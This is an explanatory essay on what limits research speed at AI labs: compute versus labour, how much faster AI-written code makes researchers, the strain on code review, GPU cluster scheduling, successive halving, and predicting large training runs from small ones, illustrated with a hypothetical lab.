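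He spoke more firmly about Gemini, saying the team was held back more by a lack of compute and research taste than by a lack of engineering work. He wondered why Google couldn't put thousands of its other engineers on the project if the work was so valuable. Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said on the same podcast that his team badly wanted more engineers. An elasticity for a whole lab averages over teams like these, and a lab can gain by moving chips to teams like Gemini's and staff to teams like Bricken's.

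### Better evidence

Ho and Whitfill later argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

Labs could also help by publishing figures they already have. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, still list experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. They ask labs how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research. They estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. Each gain would need to raise it by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They stress that the 9% figure is rough and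 has been rising. If labour and experiment compute are strong complements, it could start to fall again as research agents multiply faster than the chips for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also hope to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. A lab could give comparable teams different amounts of compute, vary the help they get from AI, and compare their results. Academics could do this with small models, but only a few companies could do it with near-frontier experiments, where the two estimates differ most. Those companies would have to divert chips from other research.

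## What happens when AI writes the research code

AI has made one kind of research labour, writing code, far more plentiful. Claude writes 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, but that figure doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. The speed-up depends on how much of their job was coding before AI, and on what happens to the rest of it.

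### Speeding up one part of a job

Suppose coding takes up a share s of the time a researcher needs to prepare an experiment, and AI makes coding k times as fast. The coding now takes s/k of the original time. Everything else still takes 1 − s. The whole job therefore takes (1 − s) + s/k of the time it used to, and

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If coding was 40% of the job and becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

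| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |

Once coding is ten times as fast, speeding it up further does little to speed up research unless coding was most of the job. The formula assumes that each experiment needs as much code as before and that the amount of other work stays the same, and both assumptions are doubtful.

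### The invented lab runs out of chips

The hypothetical lab's 50 researchers prepare 100 experiments a week. If they spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, they can prepare 156. But the lab's 1,000 accelerators can run only 120, so output rises by 20% instead of 56%. Chips now limit output instead of staff, so hiring more researchers would not increase it. Another 100 accelerators would add 12 experiments a week, though they would have added none before the speedup.

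With coding only 1.7 times as fast, the staff could have prepared 120 experiments a week, which is as many as the chips can run. Any further speed-up just makes the queue longer. With a tenfold speed-up, the queue grows by 36 experiments a week, so after ten weeks 360 are waiting and a new one has to wait three weeks to start. The delay is worst for projects in which each experiment depends on the one before.

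Researchers would have no reason to prepare more experiments than the lab can run. Preparing 120 a week takes only 77% of their time, which frees the equivalent of 11 or 12 people for other work. One good use of that time is choosing experiments more carefully. Suppose again that 60% of the experiments the staff prepare are informative. Before AI, the lab ran everything it prepared and got 60 informative experiments a week. Of the 156 it can prepare now, about 94 would be informative. If it picks 120 at random, it gets 72 informative ones. If it could identify the informative ones perfectly, it would get all 94. Ranking the prepared experiments added nothing when the chips could run them all, but it could now add up to 22 informative experiments a week, nearly twice the 12 gained from faster coding alone.

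AI might also help researchers choose what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

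Someone also has to check the work. METR found in March 2026 that the people who maintain open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. If researchers have to read the AI's code and look harder at its results, this adds a share r to the original time:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k + r).

With r at 0.1, the lab's staff can prepare 135 experiments a week instead of 156. With r at 0.2, they can prepare 119, which narrowly makes staff the limit again. At that level, they spend half as long checking code as they used to spend writing it, which isn't unreasonable for code that somebody else wrote.

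### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the average engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, before AI agents wrote much of the code. Anthropic said that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from this figure, meaning the factor by which AI tools increase what a researcher gets done. Under his strict definition, an uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

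Applied to research, Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If that were exactly true and researchers had spent half their time coding, even instant coding could at most have doubled the useful code they produced, which is far short of eight times as much. So either researchers now use more code for each piece of research, or much of the code is of little use.

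Kwa's models assume the first. He uses the CES function, with coding and all other work as the two inputs instead of labour and chips. In the Cobb-Douglas case the result is simple:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, which gives 8^0.5 = 2.83.

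Whether coding can replace other work turns out to make little difference:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less of their day coding as coding gets faster. Only an enormous speed-up could then explain why they produce eight times as much code, and it would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up could explain the increase. Kwa thinks it's reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which rules out elasticities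 of substitution below 0.5.

He also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. In that version the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, and he settles on about 2.5.

These models all assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research. They also assume that AI helps only with coding, which makes the estimate too low. If AI made other work just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The result is more sensitive to β than to the elasticity. If researchers spent 40% of their time coding before AI, as in the invented lab, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2.3, and it drops below 2 if they spent less than a third.

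Kwa worries most that AI-written code uses more lines than it needs. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift is only about 2. Kwa doubts that this explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

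Researchers may also be writing code of little value. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. Some of them may do this partly because coding with AI is fun.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his post includes an objection from his colleague Nate Rush. Rush finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. He says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and Kwa's argument fails. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure which employees the eightfold figure covers.

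Data from outside the labs support Rush's suspicion about counting lines. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. With all the AI tools together, developers saved 180% more changes but released 30% more software. New apps became more common in several app stores, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise.

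Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. Kwa's elasticity is a slightly different quantity, but if 0.25 applied to Anthropic's researchers, then under his equations coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to explain eight times as much code. That is hard to believe, so either researchers can use extra code better than software companies can, which is possible because they can always run another analysis, or much of Anthropic's new code does little for research.

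Kwa estimates the uplift to researchers, but the pace of the lab's progress also depends on chips. He quotes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace is uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.66 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall progress.

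### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial avoids having to decide what a line of code is worth, because it compares how long people take to finish tasks with and without AI. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

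METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long a task took. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

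An 18% cut in time is a speed-up of 1.22 times, and even the favourable end of the interval is only 1.61 times. However, the tools were mostly from late 2025, and Anthropic's code output more than tripled between then and mid-2026.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much AI had increased the speed of their tasks and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question. People can use AI to quickly do tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as making an interactive dashboard for a small data set, and these count fully towards speed but add little value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March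 2025, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

These are still guesses by people who chose to answer, and only about 2% of those METR emailed did. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

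Estimates from inside Anthropic are higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic considered somewhat too high. By the autumn, they reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

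An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 seems the most defensible estimate for researchers at a leading lab in mid-2026. It fits the survey's answers on value, Kwa's estimate, and Rush's correction to that estimate. Where the uplift falls within that range hardly matters for the invented lab, because any uplift above 1.2 gives it more experiments than its chips can run.

### Code review as the next limit

At most software companies, a developer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, and a colleague reads it before the company merges it. AI can multiply the number of pull requests without giving reviewers more time to read them.

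*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Most of this increase came gradually as developers used the tools more, and very little came from the order itself.

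Because the company also had more developers submitting code, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company mostly coped by handing review to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
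| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before but approved twice as many changes without commenting. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author. Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change a year later.

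Developers disagree about how much this matters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that believes human review keeps companies from benefiting fully from AI, and another that wants humans to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

The experience of the company He and colleagues studied suggests that writing code faster doesn't by itself speed up review, and that managers under pressure will review less thoroughly. There is no obvious reason why an AI lab would be different. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed code change, but found that such checks would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

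But the number of pull requests is a poor measure of the number of informative experiments. Researchers often write code for one experiment and never use it again, so ease of maintenance matters less. Errors, however, can be harder to notice. Customers complain when an app breaks, and the company undoes the change, but a bug that makes a training method look 2% better than it is may go unnoticed while the lab builds on the result for months. The low number of undone changes at a software company is therefore less reassuring for research. The company also didn't have to wait for accelerators to find out whether its code worked. And as He and colleagues stress, it was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so its gains are probably larger than most.

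A lab wouldn't want to review everything equally carefully anyway. At the October 2026 price, the invented lab's average experiment costs about $3,800 in chip rental, or roughly six hours of a researcher's time if a researcher costs as much as Anthropic's average employee, about $1.3 million a year. If one experiment in ten has a bug that ruins it, a reviewer who catches every such bug saves an average of $380 per experiment, which pays for 35 minutes of reading. For an experiment a thousand times larger, the savings would pay for several months of reading. This estimate counts only wasted chip rental, and a bug that misleads the lab can cost far more. Still, the estimate suggests that the shortage of human reviewers will be worst for large experiments and for the code that all experiments share, such as the tests that score the models.

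### Whether cheap code saves chips

The hypothetical lab gained only 20% because each experiment still took 1,120 GPU-hours. But the AI that writes the experiments can also make them run faster, find bugs before they waste chip time, and build better tools for monitoring runs. Faster coding could therefore ease the chip shortage it creates.

A 23% saving in chip time would be enough. It would cut the average experiment to about 860 GPU-hours, which would let the lab run all 156 experiments that its staff can now prepare each week. If half of the lab's chip time goes to calculations that better code could do twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.33. The chips could then run 160 experiments a week, slightly more than the staff could prepare, so staff would be the limit again.

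Anthropic tests how well each new model can speed up research code. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

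A lab can't expect its real training code to speed up anything like 52-fold. A program that one person can make four times as fast in a day was slow to begin with, whereas specialists have spent years tuning labs' main training code. The chip also limits the gain, because a program that already runs at 40% of the chip's maximum speed can do the same calculations at most 2.5 times as fast. To go further, the lab has to find a method that needs fewer calculations, and testing one usually takes more experiments. The largest gains are therefore likely to be in new, hastily written experiments that nobody would have had time to optimise before.

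Fixing bugs saves chip time too. But if large experiments lose as little time to bugs as Forethought's interviewees said, most of the savings would be in small runs, which use few chips.

Failures that affect the whole cluster waste more chip time. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two to three days. If a similar failure kept all the invented lab's accelerators from doing useful work for two days, it would waste 38,400 GPU-hours, enough for about 34 experiments. Anthropic doesn't say how much chip time Claude's faster fix saved, and a person might have simply reversed the upgrade.

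Faster coding also gives researchers more ways to use chips. If an AI can write a test in ten minutes instead of two days, they may run it without first asking whether it is worth doing, or try twenty settings instead of ten. If this doubled the size of the invented lab's average experiment, its chips could run only 60 experiments a week, compared with the 100 it completed before AI wrote any of the code. The lab would learn somewhat more from each one, but probably not twice as much.

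A lab could achieve the 23% saving by using some of its spare staff time to look for it. The saving is less likely without a deliberate effort, because a researcher who makes an experiment use less compute mostly shortens the queue for everyone else.

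## How scheduling and smaller tests get more research from the same chips

Even with AI writing the code, the invented lab can run only 120 of the 156 experiments its staff could prepare each week. It can try to get more from its chips by leaving fewer of them idle, stopping weak runs early, and testing some ideas on small models instead of large ones.

### How a shared cluster assigns jobs

Researchers submit each job with the number of chips it needs, and a program called a scheduler picks which job starts next and on which chips. If it takes jobs in the order they arrive, a researcher checking a two-minute fix may have to wait behind a colleague's hundred training runs. Labs can give some jobs priority, but then researchers with low-priority jobs may get hardly any chips, as happened to some at Google.

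Fair-share scheduling gives each team a share of the cluster instead. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) describes how this can leave one team waiting indefinitely. Two teams have the same priority and the same claim to spare chips, but one keeps submitting small jobs while the other has a single large one. Whenever a few chips come free, they go to another small job because the large one doesn't fit. NVIDIA solves this by having the scheduler track past use. Teams that have been waiting move ahead of teams that have recently used a lot of spare capacity, so the shares even out over days and weeks.

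A scheduler can also stop a running job to give its chips to another, which engineers call pre-emption. The interrupted job returns to the queue and later continues from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, or starts over if it has none. If a job on 8 GPUs saves a checkpoint every five hours, an interruption wastes about 20 GPU-hours on average.

Pre-emption lets teams lend out idle chips and take them back when needed. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how this works at Runway, which makes video-generation models. In its example, three teams have reserved 152 GPUs but are using only 88, so jobs from a shared queue run on the other 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, the scheduler stops the lowest-priority jobs on the borrowed GPUs. If jobs have equal priority, it first stops those that have run for the shortest time. Runway's GPU utilization rose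 by more than 20 percentage points. But a team can wait 20 to 30 minutes for its chips while the old jobs shut down, and researchers had to get used to saving checkpoints and having their jobs interrupted.

Large jobs are the hardest to schedule. A job that needs 112 accelerators usually can't start on 100 and add the rest later, because all of them have to work together from the start. The scheduler can either hold free chips idle until there are enough or give them to small jobs while the large one waits. *GFS* (2025), which proposes a scheduler for GPU clusters, notes that language-model jobs of this kind queue for longer than conventional deep learning jobs. If every experiment at the invented lab needed 112 accelerators, only eight could run at once, leaving 104 chips idle and limiting occupancy to 90%. Small jobs can fill such gaps, ideally ones short enough to finish before the next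 large job has enough chips to start.

Most clusters run many small jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) examined 4 million jobs on two research clusters over 11 months. The jobs used over 150 million GPU-hours, an average of roughly 38 each. Most were small, but the large ones were the most vulnerable to hardware failures.

Physical layout also matters because a large job runs faster on chips with fast connections between them. One of NVIDIA's current systems puts 72 accelerators in a rack. NVIDIA recommends packing small jobs into the last two servers of each rack, which leaves the rest for large jobs. In NVIDIA's simulation of a cluster with 5,000 servers, this brought occupancy within about 1% of the maximum. A real cluster would probably do somewhat worse, because its users are less predictable than simulated ones.

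### Ai2's scheduler

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit research organisation whose roughly 150 researchers share several thousand GPUs. At any moment, they have requested two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, explains why Ai2 replaced its old scheduler.

The old scheduler ran jobs by priority and let researchers protect their jobs from pre-emption, up to a limit for each team. Researchers faced no penalty for marking a job as high priority, and eventually every job that ran was marked that way. Researchers who couldn't start debugging jobs quickly enough began to leave idle jobs running to keep a GPU available. When a server needed repair, engineers had to negotiate with the owners of the protected jobs on it, and these negotiations took up most of the engineers' support time.

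Ai2 first tried stricter control of priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs. But teams are ready to run experiments at different times, so some GPUs sat idle while other teams waited. In October, Ai2 described a system in which managers hand out shares of GPU time instead of the GPUs themselves. If a research programme gets 70% of the cluster's time and gives half of that to one project, the project can count on 35%, however many jobs other projects submit.

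At Ai2, GPU time that is protected from interruption counts against a team's budget, so researchers now have a reason to stop their idle jobs. Ai2 also guarantees each protected job a minimum running time, after which the scheduler can give its GPUs to another job. This time-slicing prevents one long job from holding its GPUs for weeks while others wait.

The results appear in *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's post by 박정환:

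| Measure | Result in the 30-day trial |
|---|---|
| Budgeted GPU time that teams actually received | 98% overall, at least 90% for each of 15 allocations |
| Occupancy | 98%, the same as before |
| Wait that 90% of debugging jobs stayed within | 30 seconds, down from 2 hours |
| Server repairs that needed a person to step in | down 74% |

The clearest benefit of the new scheduler was that it saved researchers time. Previously, one debugging job in ten waited two hours or more, so a researcher who needed several attempts to find a bug could lose an afternoon. The cluster was already 98% full and didn't get any fuller, but some of the jobs filling it had been idle, so the amount of useful work may have increased.

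Ai2 now protects interactive sessions (in which a researcher works directly on a GPU) for at most eight hours, which researchers find less convenient. Large jobs still wait too long because the free GPUs are scattered, and Ai2 is investigating why.

Ai2 set out to give more GPU time to the most valuable research. In the trial, teams received the time their managers had budgeted for them, but the trial can't show whether the managers chose the most valuable work, which is a matter of research taste. Google Brain also made researchers spend credits to use chips, but it let them decide what was worth the credits, whereas managers at Ai2 make more of that decision in advance.

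### The most that scheduling can add

At 80% occupancy, the hypothetical lab's chips can run 120 experiments a week. At 95%, they would supply 1,000 × 168 × 0.95 = 159,600 GPU-hours, enough for 142. At 100%, they could still run only 150, six fewer than the lab's staff can prepare. Perfect scheduling could therefore give the lab a one-time 25% increase in output.

In practice, some chips always have to be in reserve or under repair. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* reports that more than 11% of the accelerators in Meta's Prometheus cluster have either failed or are waiting to replace one that fails. Meta uses 64 of the 72 accelerators in each group and keeps eight as spares. This sounds wasteful, but the cluster's first phase had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators. Within a year, Meta had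 cut that to about 11, partly by using spares. (Ai2 counts only working hardware in its occupancy figure, so its 98% isn't directly comparable with the invented lab's 80%, which includes breakdowns.)

Keeping chips very busy also makes researchers wait. If there is always another job ready when a chip comes free, then some jobs must always be in the queue. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and run one at a time on a single machine. The average time from submitting a job to finishing it is then

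average time = average job length ÷ (1 − load),

where load is the amount of arriving work as a share of what the machine can do.

| Load or occupancy | Experiments the lab's chips can run per week | Average time in the simple queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 5 job lengths |
| 90% | 135 | 10 job lengths |
| 95% | 142 | 20 job lengths |
| 98% | 147 | 50 job lengths |
| 100% | 150 | grows without limit |

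Raising chip utilization from 80% to 95% gives the lab 19% more experiments but makes the average job in this model take four times as long. A project in which each experiment depends on the previous one is worse off as a result.

The single-machine model greatly exaggerates the wait on a large cluster, where a job can start as soon as any one of many running jobs finishes. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* (2026) estimates that a pool of four GPUs should run at no more than about 70% load to keep waits short, while a pool of 400 can run above 95%. If each of the invented lab's experiments uses 8 accelerators for 140 hours, the cluster can run 125 experiments at once. The standard formula for a queue with many servers gives an average wait of a few minutes at 80% load and about ten hours at 95%.

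If the lab instead gave each of five teams 200 of its 1,000 accelerators, the average wait at 95% load would be more than three days. One team's jobs would queue while another's chips were free. This is a strong argument for giving teams shares of time on a common pool, as Ai2 does, rather than their own chips.

A lab is more likely to get large gains from chips outside its research pool. Customers use fewer chips at night, and Runway says its demand can fall to less than half its daily peak. It lends the spare GPUs to research and takes them back before the morning. The invented lab uses 1,500 accelerators to serve customers. If half of them were free for eight hours each night, they would supply 42,000 GPU-hours a week. At 80% occupancy, that is enough for 30 more experiments, compared with 22 from raising the research pool's occupancy to 95%. The lab would get somewhat fewer than 30, because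 research jobs have to tolerate interruptions and moving GPUs between the customer and research clusters takes time (20 to 60 minutes each way at Runway).

A chip can also sit idle while assigned to a job. In reinforcement learning, a model typically generates a batch of answers and then learns from them, and the chips for one phase often wait for the other to finish. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) describes software that saves the state of a paused job and lets another job use its chips. In early benchmarks, it raised the share of time the accelerators were working from about 40% to 70%, with no loss of accuracy. That is 1.75 times as much work from the same chips, with no increase in occupancy. If the invented lab spent a fifth of its chip time on such jobs, the software would let it run about 131 experiments a week instead of 120. The gain would probably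 be smaller in practice, because Google sells this computing time and early benchmarks tend to be favourable.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Researchers often run many versions of an experiment to find the best one. A scheduler is designed to finish every job, but researchers can save a lot of compute by stopping the unpromising versions.

Successive halving automatically stops weaker runs early. If a researcher wants to compare sixteen mixtures of proofs and ordinary text, and fully training a model on each takes 16 units of compute, training all sixteen would take 256 units. Successive halving instead gives each mixture a short run, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each remaining mixture, and repeats.

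| Round | Mixtures left | Units for each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | | 80 |

The total is less than a third of 256, and it falls to 48 if the surviving runs continue from their checkpoints instead of starting again each round. Continuing also cuts the elapsed time from 31 units (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) to 16, the same as training all the mixtures in full side by side.

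Successive halving finds the best mixture only if that mixture does well early. It must be among the best eight after a sixteenth of its training, the best four after an eighth, the best two after a quarter, and the better of those two at the halfway point. A mixture with many difficult proofs might teach the model little at first but the most by the end, and successive halving would discard it in the first round. The learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, causes a similar problem. A run whose learning rate is still high often looks worse than one whose rate has already fallen, then overtakes it when its own rate falls.

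A short test may also drop the better of two mixtures by chance if they differ by less than the random variation between runs. This does little harm, because the lab keeps one that is nearly as good. Discarding one that starts slowly but would do better in a longer run can do much more harm, and the lab will probably never learn of the mistake.

A method called Hyperband reduces the risk by running several versions of successive halving, some with many candidates and short runs, others with fewer candidates and longer runs. A slow starter then has a better chance of surviving in at least one version, but running several versions uses up part of the savings.

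The invented lab could gain more from early stopping than from better scheduling. Suppose half its experiment compute went to comparisons like the one above. With successive halving, each comparison would use 80 units of compute instead of 256, which would cut the average experiment from 1,120 GPU-hours to 735. The lab's chips could then run 183 experiments a week, more than the 156 its staff can prepare. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, expects abundant AI labour to save compute partly through early stopping. But early stopping helps only when a lab wants the best of many similar candidates. A test of a single new idea, or of how a gain changes over a long run, has to continue to the end.

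### Systems that choose their own experiments

Successive halving chooses which runs to continue, but a person still chooses the candidates. Older tuning software picks the next settings to try, using past results to estimate which are promising and which are still uncertain. It can only search among settings that someone has listed in advance. Language models can also change the code, so they can propose ideas that nobody listed.

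Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simple system of this kind, autoresearch, in March 2026. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it briefly, and keeps the change if the model improves. Karpathy reported that in about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Applied together to a model twice as deep, those changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% saving on code he had already tuned by hand. But both models were tiny compared with those at leading labs, and a system that judges every change by a short run is biased, like successive halving, against changes whose benefits appear only later in training.

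Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models write many versions of a program, scores them automatically, and builds on the best. One of its programs improved how Google assigns jobs to machines across its data centres, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. For the invented lab, 0.7% more chip time would add less than one experiment a week. At Google's size it is an enormous amount of computing, so the largest labs have the most to gain from searching for small savings.

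Both systems worked on problems where solutions could be scored quickly and reliably. So did the agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project on supervising stronger models, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An automated system can test thousands of ideas on few chips only if each test is small, so its usefulness depends on how well small tests predict the results of large ones.

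### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers measure a language model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. As a lab uses more compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, roughly

loss = E + A × C^(−b).

C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b depend on the method. A lab can train several small models, fit the curve to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

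According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The best settings can also carry over from small models to larger ones. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues describe a way to set up networks so that the best learning rate stays about the same as they grow. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model once.

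A lab needs tests at more than one size to compare two methods. Suppose a new method B starts with a 10% higher loss, excluding E, than an established method A, but improves slightly faster with compute because its b is 0.06 instead of 0.05.

| Compute, relative to the smallest test | Loss above E with B, compared with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% higher |
| 1,000 | 2.7% higher |
| about 14,000 | equal |
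| 1,000,000 | 4.2% lower |

A lab that tested B only at the smallest size would drop it. One that ran tests at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units would see B lose every time, but by less and less, and could work out that B should win in a run of a million units. These four tests use 1,111 units, about a tenth of a percent of the large run. However, the lab has to measure a difference of 0.01 between two exponents, which random variation between runs can easily hide.

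There is good evidence that the most important advances behave like method B. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested explained only about a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others would multiply that by less than ten.

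They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage was much larger for large models. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to the Transformer. For small models, algorithms had improved far less than previously assumed.

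This estimate assumes that trends from fairly small models continue at larger scale, which is the assumption in question. Still, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from many of the other innovations changed little with scale. This suggests that a lab can judge most improvements on small models but risks missing the rare one that matters most.

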